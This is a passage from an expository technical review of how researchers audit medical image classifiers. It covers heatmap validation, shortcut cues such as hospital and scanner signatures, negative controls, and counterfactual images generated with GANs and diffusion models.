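A heatmap can accurately show what a model responds to even when the model predicts poorly. The TP53 models in the benchmark had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and patch flipping scored their heatmaps in the same way as those of the nearly perfect tumour detectors. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues therefore also compared heatmaps of four breast cancer slides with laboratory measurements of where particular genes were active. The measurements came from spatial transcriptomics, which records gene activity at many points across a tissue section.

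The researchers cut the slides into regions and trained a transformer to predict only the total activity of a gene in each region. They then checked whether the heatmaps showed where in the tissue the gene was active, which was not in the training data. For the gene FASN, the maps from Single, LRP and Integrated Gradients had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from about 0.15 on one slide to 0.64 on another. Attention was consistently worse. Four patients are very few, and a map that only separated tumour from other tissue might also correlate with a gene that is more active in tumours. But the measurement is independent of both the model and the pathologist's expectations, unlike tests based on overlap or removal.

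The HPV models are the closest example of models responding to a feature that cannot be named. Pathologists know some signs of infection, such as dense groups of immune cells in the tumour, but diagnosis relies on laboratory tests. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each infected slide, used software to count the cells of each type in them, and grouped the slides by these counts.

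In one group, the highlighted patches contained many immune cells inside the tumour, a familiar sign of HPV. In another, the immune cells lay outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours are common there, so the model may have learned to recognise the organ instead of the infection. A third group had mostly tumour cells and few immune cells. On five of its slides, the pathologist found no typical signs of HPV anywhere and saw features more typical of uninfected tumours. The model may have detected a feature that the pathologist did not recognise, but a high proportion of tumour cells is too common in uninfected cancers to be that feature.

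## Audits of trained models that found hidden cues

The HPV models may have learned to recognise the tonsil, and a heatmap can't show whether they did, because the infected tumours and the tonsil tissue lie in the same patches. Researchers can investigate such questions by removing the part of the image that ought to matter, testing the model on slides from a hospital absent from its training data, or training the same kind of network to predict something the images should not reveal. These audits have exposed cues in models whose accuracy looked good. In a few cases, researchers confirmed that a cue exists but could not identify it.

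### Microscope images without the cells

Lior Shamir published an early control of this kind in *Assessing the efficacy of low-level image content descriptors for computer-based fluorescence microscopy image analysis* (2011). He removed the cells from fluorescence images and had software classify the remaining background. The software still did better than chance, although the classes were supposed to differ only in their cells. Images of one class often come from one slide and one session at the microscope, so the background light or the camera's noise can reveal the class. Shamir's software used ready-made measurements of texture and brightness, but a deep network trained on the same images could use the same background cues.

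The control, which removes the cells, shows that the background contains usable information, but a classifier trained on the complete images may ignore that information if the cells offer an easier cue. Painting every cell black leaves silhouettes that still show the number and size of the cells, so it is safer to use patches that never contained a cell.

Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie (2024), in *Grad-CAMO*, measured how much of a heatmap falls on the cell. They used Cell Painting, a staining method that marks several parts of the cell with six fluorescent dyes, to image liver cells grown in a three-dimensional gel. The cells were either untreated or exposed to one of five doses of the drug stavudine. They cut out a small block of image around each cell and trained a network to predict the dose. On wells it had not seen in training, the network was right 85% of the time, compared with about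 17% for guessing among the six groups.

The Grad-CAMO score is the share of the Grad-CAM map that lies inside the outline of the central cell. With $G_v$ for the map's value at point $v$ of the block,

$$\text{Grad-CAMO} = \frac{\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{cell}} G_v}{\sum_{v} G_v}$$

The average score was 0.26, and only 30% of the cells scored above 0.25. Some maps concentrated on the central cell, some on a neighbouring cell, and some on background where people could see no sign of the dose. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe the last two patterns as cheating.

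Every cell in a well received the same dose, so looking at neighbouring cells is a sound way to predict it. This causes trouble because biologists reuse the network's internal activity as a description of one particular cell. The network's apparent use of the background is more worrying, but the only evidence for it comes from Grad-CAM, as the team did not blank the background to see whether the predictions changed. Each block is about 45 micrometres wide, so a cell 20 micrometres across would fill about 16% of it, and a map spread evenly over the block would score about 0.16. The average score of 0.26 is closer to that baseline than to the score of a map centred on the cell.

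The layout of the culture plate is a stronger reason for suspicion. Each dose occupied two adjacent wells in the same row, one for training and one for testing. If the rows differed in anything else, such as how densely the cells had grown, that difference would predict the dose as well in the test wells as in the training wells. The network's features also grouped cells by which of four places in the well the microscope had photographed, even after a standard correction for such effects. The place is unrelated to the dose, so the features certainly contain more than the drug's effect.

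### A mutation, or the tissue that goes with it

A hidden cue can be real biology. In *Deceptive learning in histopathology* (2022; published in the journal *Histopathology* in 2024), Shahamatdar, Saeed-Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 221 whole-slide images from patients with lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer. The networks did better than chance at distinguishing tumours with a mutation in the gene KRAS from tumours with a mutation in EGFR, which pathologists cannot do by eye.

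The team then tested the networks on tissue obtained by laser capture microdissection, in which a technician uses a laser to cut selected cells out of a section for separate analysis. The networks failed on this tissue. They had been using the tumour's growth pattern, or histological subtype, which occurs more often with one mutation than with the other. In the same study, networks that detected tumours or identified a tumour's organ of origin learned trustworthy strategies, so the fault lay with the mutation task and its data.

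A model can score above chance using only such a cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of KRAS tumours and 30% of EGFR tumours have a certain growth pattern. A model that predicts "KRAS" when the pattern is present and "EGFR" when it is absent is right for 60% of the KRAS tumours and 70% of the EGFR tumours, or 65% overall if the groups are equally large. Among tumours that all have the pattern, it always predicts "KRAS", so it does no better than chance at telling the two types apart.

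A heatmap probably wouldn't have revealed the cue here, since the growth pattern is a property of the tumour and any sensible heatmap highlights the tumour. Testing on slides from another hospital might not have revealed it either, because the pattern and the mutation can occur together at every hospital. The problem seems common. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) describes a University of Warwick study that found that other molecular and clinical factors frequently confound models that predict cancer biomarkers from routine slides.

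### Hospital signatures

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of tumour slides and genetic data from many hospitals, and much of the field trains models on it. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. Networks could easily identify which hospital had submitted a slide, even after the usual colour corrections. Survival, tumour stage and mutation rates also differed between hospitals. If 80% of one hospital's tumours have a mutation and 20% of another's do, a network can predict the mutation with 80% accuracy by recognising the hospital.

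Howard and colleagues found that the signature a hospital leaves on its slides inflates measured accuracy when slides from that hospital appear in both the training and the test data. They recommend putting all of a hospital's slides in one set or the other. Dividing hospitals without balancing the classes may leave one set with hardly any mutated tumours, so they use an optimisation program to assign hospitals in the way that best balances the classes. They also report that a patient's ethnicity can be inferred from the hospital's signature, so a model could treat ethnic groups differently without responding to anything in the patients' tissue.

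In 2023, *Biased data, biased AI* extended the finding to 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained only on photographs of non-medical objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from KimiaNet, a network of the same design trained to classify the cancers in TCGA, reached more than 86%. Part of this accuracy may come from differences in tumour type, because some institutions sent mainly one kind of tumour, and features that identify the tumour then also help identify the institution.

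De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, avoided this problem by choosing five cancer types and five centres so that each cancer type came from at least three centres. They tested ten pathology foundation models, large networks trained on many unlabelled tissue images. Other researchers use such a model to turn image patches into embeddings, then train a small classifier on them, so a hospital signal in the embeddings carries over to every classifier trained on them.

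The team looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, meaning the patches with the most similar embeddings, and added up two counts over all 2,000 patches:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

The ratio for a patch is the number of neighbours that share its cancer type divided by the number that share its centre, so counts of 30 and 40 give 0.75. Only Virchow2 had an overall ratio above 1, at 1.2, while Phikon-v2 had 0.74. Patches from the same slide share both cancer type and centre, so any among the neighbours add equally to both counts and pull the ratio towards 1.

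A second test avoids this weakness. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours. When the vote was wrong, they checked which centres had supplied the neighbours that showed the wrong cancer. They restricted this test to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides. These neighbours cannot come from the same slide as the patch, because they show a different cancer. If the embeddings contained no trace of the centre, one in five of them should have come from the patch's own centre. Among the closest such neighbours under Phikon-v2, more than 95% did, which shows that the classifier was matching patches by hospital rather than by disease when it made these errors.

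Kömen, de Jong and colleagues built a larger benchmark, PathoROB, and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, it covers about 100,000 patches from 34 centres, and a patch's centre could be identified from the features of 20 foundation models with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a malignant patch normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between a model's robustness and the amount of data used to train it, which suggests that more data helps, although the centre could still be identified from the features of all 20 models.

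PathoROB's version of the index ignores neighbours that share both labels or neither. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out that this can leave very few neighbours to count. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node images, fewer than half of the patches contributed to any model's score, and different models were in effect scored on different patches. Grisi and colleagues therefore search further out, finding for each patch the five nearest patches of the same tissue class from another centre and the five nearest of the other class from the same centre. They compare the average distances to the two groups to get a margin between −1 and 1, which is positive if the patches of the same tissue class are closer.

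The results for six of the models are below. Both accuracies are for predictions made by a vote among nearest neighbours, and they are balanced so that each class or centre counts equally.

| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, medical centre | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 13% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 9% |
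| UNI | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on ordinary photographs) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 35% |

Hibou-L is almost as good as Virchow2 at recognising tumour, yet it places nearly all patches closer to different tissue from the same hospital than to the same tissue from another hospital. Accuracy on the medical task does not show this. The network in the last row, which learned from ordinary photographs, identifies the hospital 91% of the time, so detecting the hospital signature does not require a pathology model. Twelve of the 20 pathology models had a median margin no higher than that network's.

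Developers have begun to treat a model's sensitivity to the hospital an image came from as a fault they can repair. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten existing models to reduce this sensitivity. PathoROB's creators tried corrections that leave the model unchanged, and these reduced the hospital-related errors but did not eliminate them.

### Information that is present and information that is used

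If the hospital can be predicted from an embedding, the embedding contains information about the hospital, but a classifier trained on it may not use that information. Grisi and colleagues found that models with higher margins tended to lose less accuracy when the training data contained a hospital shortcut. This connects the presence of hospital information to its use, but a direct test of use has to vary the shortcut itself.

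An October 2026 report on bias from photoacoustic imaging hardware is based on such a test, published in *Scientific Reports* in June. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied scanners that send laser pulses into the body and record the ultrasound that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. They had images of the calves of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs, taken with two scanners of the same commercial model.

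Both scanners had visible flaws. One had broken sensors, which left streaks, and a ring-shaped noise pattern. In the other, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The team corrected all of these flaws, and the visible differences shrank considerably. A network could still tell the scanners apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. On squares of tissue 3 millimetres wide, it reached 0.98 with images at several wavelengths and 0.74 with a single wavelength. The remaining signature must therefore be spread through the image, so cropping is unlikely to remove it.

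Bender and colleagues then chose subsets of people in which the scanner predicted the disease to different degrees, measured by the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If half the people are ill and each scanner imaged half of the whole group, a coefficient of 0.5 means that one scanner imaged 75% of the ill people and 25% of the healthy people. A network trained on data with that imbalance did well on test data with the same imbalance, but its performance dropped when the imbalance weakened or reversed. It tended to classify people from one scanner as ill and people from the other as healthy. A network trained on balanced data did about equally well on all the test sets.

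The bias was already noticeable at a coefficient of 0.25, which in the same example is a split of 62.5% to 37.5%. A small study could end up with such a split by chance. The disease was also hard to recognise, with an AUC of about 0.77, while the scanner was trivially easy to recognise, so a network would tend to learn the scanner first. Even in the network trained on balanced data, the early layers contained more information about the scanner than about the disease, although the network apparently made little use of the scanner information.

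The two scanners were different versions of the same model, one with European safety certification and one without, so two identical machines may differ less. Either way, if an audit finds that a network's features reveal which scanner produced an image, the network could be using the scanner as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Only a test on data with a different mix of scanners and diagnoses can show whether it does.

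### Biases that heatmaps did expose

Heatmaps helped somewhat in the photoacoustic study. As the imbalance grew, the average Grad-CAM map shifted from the middle of the calf to areas that should not matter, such as the region above the skin. When the scanner used was perfectly correlated with disease, the map showed an arc that matched the ring-shaped noise of one scanner. The team already knew about that noise and could recognise it.

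*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) makes the most detailed case for using heatmaps to find biases in pathology data. It demonstrates the method on three biases, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to produce the heatmaps.

In an existing dataset of 2,116 breast tissue images, the label described only the cell in the centre. Heatmaps clearly showed that a network trained on these images concentrated on the centre, and it sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. Training on randomly placed crops spread the relevance out and raised the AUC by about 5%. A second experiment in the same study added a square of 5 by 5 pixels to the corner of every cancer image. The network reached 100% accuracy, and its heatmaps highlighted the square. A third experiment left dead tissue out of the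 training data for a melanoma network, whose heatmaps then marked large areas of dead tissue as cancer.

These are good demonstrations, but Hägele and colleagues knew about all three biases beforehand and had built in two of them. A less conspicuous result in the same study is better evidence. The team used thousands of cells labelled by a pathologist to check how well the heatmaps separated cancer cells from other cells. The melanoma network did worse than the breast and lung cancer networks. The team traced this to two of the five test images, in which the heatmap gave small positive scores to lymphocytes, immune cells that often invade tumours. Without those two images, the AUC for separating the cells was 94%.

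The heatmap unexpectedly showed relevance on lymphocytes, a cue that can be named. Lymphocytes often accompany melanoma, so a network might learn to treat them as a sign of cancer and could then classify inflamed healthy skin as cancerous. The heatmap could reveal this cue because the lymphocytes were separate objects in their own locations, and a pathologist had already labelled every object in the image. If the network had responded to the texture of the cancer cells, the same map would have shown relevance on those cells, and nobody would have looked further. The relevance scores on the lymphocytes were small, and the team did not remove the lymphocytes to test whether they affected the diagnosis.

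### Race, beer and refried beans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, and it stayed high on images from hospitals that had not supplied training data. The team then tried hard to find out how the networks predicted race.

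The researchers first tested explanations a doctor might suggest for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index on its own predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while diagnoses and breast density on mammograms each reached 0.61. Bones might look denser in one group than in another, so the researchers capped the brightest pixels to remove that information, but the networks still predicted race well. They also masked different parts of the image and found that no single region was necessary.

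They also filtered the images by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the chest to fine ones a few pixels wide. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves, which blurs the picture, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine ones, which leaves edges and grain. The networks could predict race from either kind of filtered image, even after high-pass filtering so severe that experts could no longer recognise the picture as an X-ray.

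One possible reason the cue survived these tests is that the networks add up many weak cues. Suppose there are 100 independent measurements, each of which differs between two groups by 0.3 standard deviations. One measurement alone separates the groups with an AUC of 0.58, little better than chance. All 100 together reach 0.98, and any 50 of them still reach 0.93. Masking half the image would then reduce performance only slightly, and occluding small squares would not reveal any important region. It is unknown whether networks detect race in X-rays this way. If they do, the correct answer to "which feature?" would be a list of many small differences.

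Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, chose labels that an X-ray cannot show. They trained small, standard networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Hill and colleagues traced the predictions to a complex mix of other variables that are associated with diet and can be inferred from the images. They also found that preprocessing could not simply remove the image features responsible.

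The TP53 models in the whole-slide benchmark had AUCs no higher than the one in the beer result. The two tasks have little in common, and the TP53 models may well respond to real effects of the mutation. But an AUC of that size is not, on its own, evidence of a biological signal, because a network can reach it on a label that has no biological signal in the image.

Some predictive patterns may be invisible to people. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) studies patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by changes too slight for people to notice. Networks restricted to these patterns identified the tissue type in small pathology images with 59% accuracy, against 11% for guessing, and recognised pneumonia in chest X-rays with 82% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. On the tissue images, networks that could use all patterns scored 89%, while those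 that relied mainly on patterns that withstand such changes scored 76%. The extra 13 percentage points come from information that a person looking at the right spot would probably miss. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so some of the patterns could be traces of the scanner or of image compression.

### What each check rules out

None of the following checks requires a heatmap.

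| Check | What researchers do | What a good result makes unlikely | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sites | Train on some hospitals or laboratories and test on others | The model depends on the stain or scanner of the training sites | A confounder that exists everywhere, such as a growth pattern that goes with a mutation |
| Blanked regions | Remove the background, or remove the cells and keep the background | The model needs the region that was removed | Anything in the region that remains |
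| Frequency filters | Keep only coarse or only fine detail | The model needs the detail that was filtered out | Any property visible at the remaining scale |
| Negative controls | Train the same network on a label that the images should not reveal | The images contain an easy confounder of that kind | A confounder tied only to the real label |

A bad result can also be ambiguous. Accuracy may fall at a new hospital because the model relied on the old hospital's stain, or because the new stain makes a valid feature harder to detect, and these problems need different remedies. Shahamatdar and colleagues could interpret their bad result because they had a specific alternative explanation, the growth pattern, and a test set suited to it. Interpretation also depends on which data are held out. In the stavudine experiment, the held-out wells were next to the training wells, in the same row. Researchers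 who classify fly synapses have held out whole brain regions and whole cell lineages, which is a much more demanding test than holding out random synapses.

Researchers can use blanked or filtered images in two ways. Giving them to the existing model tests whether that model depends on the removed part, although it may also fail because the altered images are unlike its training data. Training a new model on the altered images avoids this problem, but shows only whether the remaining part contains enough information. It is best to do both. If the existing model fails without the background and a new model succeeds on the background alone, there is little doubt that the existing model relies on the background.

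Negative controls are cheap in cell biology and deserve wider use. A laboratory can grow untreated cells in several wells and train the network to tell the wells apart. Any success must come from staining, position on the plate or chance differences between the cultures. The accuracy is therefore a measure of how much of the network's success on treated cells could come from the same sources. For the malaria smears, biologists could group the slides from uninfected patients by staining day or batch and test whether the same small network also reaches 74% when telling those groups apart.

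A model may pass all four of these checks without anyone knowing what feature it responds to. Suppose a drug makes nuclei slightly larger and their DNA stain slightly brighter in every laboratory that tries it. One network measures the size and another the brightness. Both work at new sites and fail when the nuclei are blanked. Blurred images still show both properties, and neither network can tell two untreated wells apart. The checks cover only the cue's location, coarseness and origin, which are the same for both features, so they give identical results for the two networks. Only images in which one property changes without the other would distinguish the networks, and such images cannot be obtained at will.

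## Generated images that show what would change the prediction

Image-generating software can come close to producing two images of the same cell that differ in only one property. It takes an image that the classifier labels "untreated" and alters it until the prediction becomes "treated". If the nucleus in the altered image is larger but no brighter, the network probably responds to size. A heatmap would have highlighted the nucleus whether the network responded to its size or its brightness. The pair can also show changes that have no particular location, such as a colour shift over the whole image, and can show added structures that the original lacks.

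### Why the search cannot work on pixels

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe the usual formulation of the task. For a classifier $f$, an original image $x$ and a desired class $c$, the counterfactual is

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde x}\; L\big(f(\tilde x),\, c\big) + \lambda\, R(\tilde x,\, x)$$

Here $L$ is large when the prediction is far from $c$, $R$ measures how much the image has changed, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise large changes.

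Computing the gradient for every pixel and adjusting the pixels step by step tends to produce **adversarial noise**, a faint pattern that flips the prediction but that people can't see. Suppose a linear classifier has one weight for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01 in no visible order. Shifting every pixel in the direction of its weight by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one brightness step in an ordinary image file, changes the score by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 2. That can move a probability from 27% to 73%. Brightening a whole nucleus of 500 pixels by 0.4 would typically change the score by only about 0.09, because the positive and negative weights mostly cancel.

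The noise is a valid solution to the formula and reveals a real weakness of the classifier, but the two images look the same to the biologist. A larger $\lambda$ makes the change even fainter. Allowing only a few pixels to change would rule out noise spread over the image, but as Goldwasser and Hooker point out, it would also rule out a simple change in lighting. The search therefore has to be limited to the ways real images differ.

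Generative models provide this limit. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. A generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image $G(z)$, while a discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. After training, the search can adjust the code instead of the pixels:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f_c\big(G(z)\big)$$

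where $f_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $\eta$ is the step size. A code often has about 512 numbers, which leaves much less room for pixel noise. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that software has added to training images. It can then create an image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. To edit a real image, software runs these steps backwards to find the noise that would regenerate the image, then runs them forwards again with a different class label or code.

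One image may have several valid counterfactuals. For a classifier that adds up pixel values, either a larger nucleus or a brighter one can change the prediction. A counterfactual shows one change that is sufficient, but the classifier may also respond to others.

### Translating cells from one condition to another

Lamiable and colleagues trained a GAN without a classifier. Its generator receives a condition label, such as "infected", and a random code. Using the same code with two labels gives two images of the same imaginary cells, one in each condition. Blending between them produces a short video of the change, although real cells need not pass through the intermediate stages.

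Comparing generated pairs of images of the same cell removes the natural variation between cells. A study that compares different cells needs roughly 1,600 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in a measurement. In an ideal set of generated pairs, the measurement rises in every pair, so a viewer might notice the change after seeing a few pairs.

The team first tested the method on changes that people can see. The drug nocodazole breaks the Golgi apparatus, a compact structure near the middle of the cell, into scattered pieces. The team measured the average size of the Golgi spots in 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated images, both real and generated. Treatment changed the average in the same direction and by a similar amount, about 76 units in real images and 93 in generated ones. But the generated images varied only about half as much as the real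 ones, so the effect relative to the spread within each group was larger, at 1.08 standard deviations compared with 0.40. This makes the effect look more consistent than it is. In a second test, in which a protein moves into the nucleus, the standardised effects were almost equal, at 2.87 and 2.75.

The team then turned to conditions that looked the same to experts:

| Translation | What changed in the generated images | Check on real images |
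|---|---|---|
| Blood smears, uninfected to infected | Paler cells with less haemoglobin, more cells with spiky outlines, less staining debris | Small shifts in how common pale and spiky cells were |
| Neurons, mutated to repaired | More neurons, longer branches, fewer undifferentiated cells, and the protein alpha-synuclein moving from cytoplasm to nucleus | A 10% difference in the ratio of neurons to other cells, and longer branches |
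| Breast cancer cells, untreated to a low drug dose | Fewer cells; less cytoplasm with cytochalasin D, more with taxol or nocodazole | The standard measurement of cytoplasm area agreed |

The last column contains the important evidence. Software can generate any number of images, so a tiny p-value computed from them mainly shows that the generator is consistent. For the blood smears, Lamiable and colleagues labelled about 200 cells by hand for each feature, trained networks to recognise pale and spiky cells, and used these networks to measure in real images what the generated images had suggested. The real images came from the same 200 slides that had trained the GAN, though, so smears from new patients would be a stronger test. Pale cells are also not specific to malaria, and the surplus of neurons could be an effect of the mutation or of how well one culture happened to develop.

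The GAN could not edit real images. When the team looked for the code that would reproduce a given photograph, the result sometimes had important details swapped or structures in the wrong place. *PhenDiff* (Bourou, Boyer and colleagues, 2024) largely solved this problem with a diffusion model. Its squared error for reconstructing real untreated images was 415, compared with 1,896 for the best GAN-based alternative. The model altered real images of breast cancer cells to show how the cells would look at several doses of three drugs. In the altered images, even low doses of latrunculin B seemed to shrink the cytoplasm, and low doses of nocodazole seemed to extend it. These changes were hardly visible in the real images.

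To validate the low-dose results, Bourou and colleagues computed 215 standard measurements on real and generated images. For each measurement, they correlated the real and generated averages across the doses of a drug, and most correlations were strong. But a correlation across all doses can be strong even when the generated change at a low dose is wrong. For example, if a measurement has real averages of 10, 10.1, 12 and 20 at four rising doses and generated averages of 10, 9.9, 12 and 20, the correlation is almost perfect, although the real average rises at the second dose and the generated one falls. A better test of an invisible change would compare real and generated differences at the low doses alone.

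### Bringing the classifier back in

These translations do not reveal which differences a classifier uses. The malaria network might respond to pale cells, spiky cells, debris or all three, and the GAN would produce the same images in each case. Lamiable and colleagues regard the absence of a classifier as an advantage, because a classifier would add its own biases to the comparison. That is a good reason to omit it when studying what an infection does to blood, but deciding whether to trust a particular classifier requires images that depend on it.

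*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) builds the classifier into a diffusion model. An encoder network turns each image into a code, and the method appends the classifier's score to that code. Training penalises the model if the classifier scores the regenerated image differently from the original. Another training step finds directions in the space of codes, each of which has a similar effect on every image and a different effect from the other directions. The method then ranks the directions by how far they move the classifier's score.

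For breast cancer cells given the highest dose of latrunculin B, one direction removed nearly all the cells, another removed most of the cytoplasm, and a third moved the nuclei closer together and dimmed the actin stain. All three changes match known effects of the drug, but anyone can see those effects at this dose. The structural similarity between the original and altered images was only 0.22, so the altered images do not show a minimal change.

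The effect on the Golgi apparatus was subtler, and every direction showed the same scattering. Bourou and colleagues measured the Golgi area in real images to confirm the effect, but they report the larger area in untreated cells in the text and in treated cells in the figure caption. DiffEx is a sensible way to separate several cues, but it still needs to be tested on a classifier whose cue is unknown beforehand and later confirmed in real cells.

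### Tumour patches and whole slides

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes MoPaDi, a system that combines a diffusion model with multiple-instance learning. An encoder turns each tissue patch into a code of 512 numbers, and a classifier uses these codes to predict the slide's class. MoPaDi moves a patch's code in the direction that would most increase the other class's score, then generates an image from the changed code. The team did this for the five patches that contributed most to each slide's prediction.

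They studied microsatellite instability in most detail. This build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA affects the treatment of colorectal cancer. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.73. Three pathologists reviewed 52 sequences of images. As the prediction moved towards instability, glands disappeared, tumour cells formed solid sheets and mucus increased. Cell-counting software also found more immune cells. Pathologists already associate all of these changes with instability. But the reviewers ticked features on a prepared list, so the survey was unlikely to reveal an unfamiliar one.

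Many of the images also changed colour in ways that matched differences between hospitals. To separate stain from tissue structure, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each pair. One hybrid, $x_s$, had the original structure with the new stain, and the other, $x_m$, had the new structure with the original stain. If $s$ is the classifier's raw score for the target class, the stain's share of the change is

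$$\varphi_{\text{stain}} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(s(x_s) - s(x)\big) + \big(s(x') - s(x_m)\big)\Big]$$

and structure accounts for the rest. With scores of 0 for the original, 1 for the new stain alone, 6 for the new structure alone and 9 for both, the stain gets 2 and the structure 7.

Across 108 patients, the median increase in the instability score was 8.9, with 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from stain. The team reasonably concludes that structure dominates, but a stain change of this size could still change the prediction in a borderline case. If the other class's score stayed the same, an increase of 1.1 would triple the predicted odds of instability. The team also cautions that their method may not separate stain from structure perfectly.

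Sometimes the features that stay the same are informative. When MoPaDi altered images of squamous lung cancer to resemble adenocarcinoma, almost all the predictions flipped, but some images kept squamous features that would be unusual in an adenocarcinoma. For those images, the classifier's prediction could evidently change without these features disappearing.

Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026), in *SCALE*, extended the approach from patches, which are a tiny part of a slide, to whole slides. They find visual concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a patch's embedding with a few active units. They then choose a concept associated with the target class, shift the embeddings of selected patches towards typical examples of it, and redraw those patches with a diffusion model. They start with the patches that have the most attention. Choosing patches this way changed the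 prediction at least as much as choosing them at random in all nine tasks.

The amount of tissue that had to change varied greatly. A normal colon slide had a tumour probability near 1 after about 6% of its patches changed. In prostate cancer, changing about 1% raised the probability of the most aggressive growth pattern above 0.9. But for head and neck tumours without HPV, the probability of infection passed 0.5 only after half the patches had changed, and reached about 0.7 when all of them had. The cell pattern that SCALE introduced was apparently not enough to bring the probability close to 1. The classifier may also respond to something the edit did not add, such as immune cells or the surrounding tonsil tissue.

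Six pathologists assessed 30 cases, with two pathologists on each case. In 58 of the 60 assessments, they found the altered image closer to the target class than the original was. This shows that SCALE draws what its users request. It is weaker evidence of what the classifier responds to, because SCALE selects a concept for its association with the class before it generates an image. If the classifier responded to a property that no concept captured, the generated images might never show that property.

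### Five skin-cancer classifiers

In the most thorough audit of this kind, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. For each classifier, they trained a generator $G(x, c)$ to alter an image $x$ so that the result looks real, the classifier's output falls in a chosen range $c$, and converting the result back approximately restores the original.

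An earlier version of their technique had a flaw that also matters for cell images. Its discriminator compared generated images with real images that had received the same prediction. If images classified as malignant often contained a ruler, the generator would learn to add rulers, even if they had no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues instead had the discriminator compare generated images with real images regardless of their prediction, so adding a ruler no longer helps the generator unless it also changes the prediction. This is the best available way to avoid confusing differences between groups with the features a classifier uses, and it takes little extra work.

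For each photograph, the generator produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version. Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which or which classifier was involved. They first described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had described 100 pairs, the team grouped the descriptions into standard terms, but the dermatologists could still add new terms.

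Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was the ModelDerm classifier when tested on a type of close-up image it had never trained on. The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including brown spots, hair, skin grooves and an overall pink tint. Darker surrounding skin pushed them towards "malignant", most clearly in a classifier trained only on light skin.

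DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of the pink tint by using a simple program to shift the colours of 20,260 real images and running all five classifiers on them. As the generated images had suggested, making an image pinker shifted the predictions of the classifier DeepDerm towards benign and those of the app Scanoma towards malignant. This test didn't use a generator, so it is much stronger evidence than the pairs alone.

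### Changes that come from the generator

A generator can introduce artefacts, which are changes to an image that have nothing to do with the classifier. Goldwasser and Hooker show a handwritten 6 that a network mistook for a 0. The probability the network gave to the correct digit rose from 0.15 to 0.70 during the search, but encoding and redrawing the image, without any deliberate edit, had already raised it to 0.27. More than a fifth of the increase therefore came from the redrawing. It's safer to compare the counterfactual with the redrawn image than with the original. Comparing two opposing counterfactuals, as DeGrave and colleagues did, has a similar effect, because anything the generator does to both versions cancels out.

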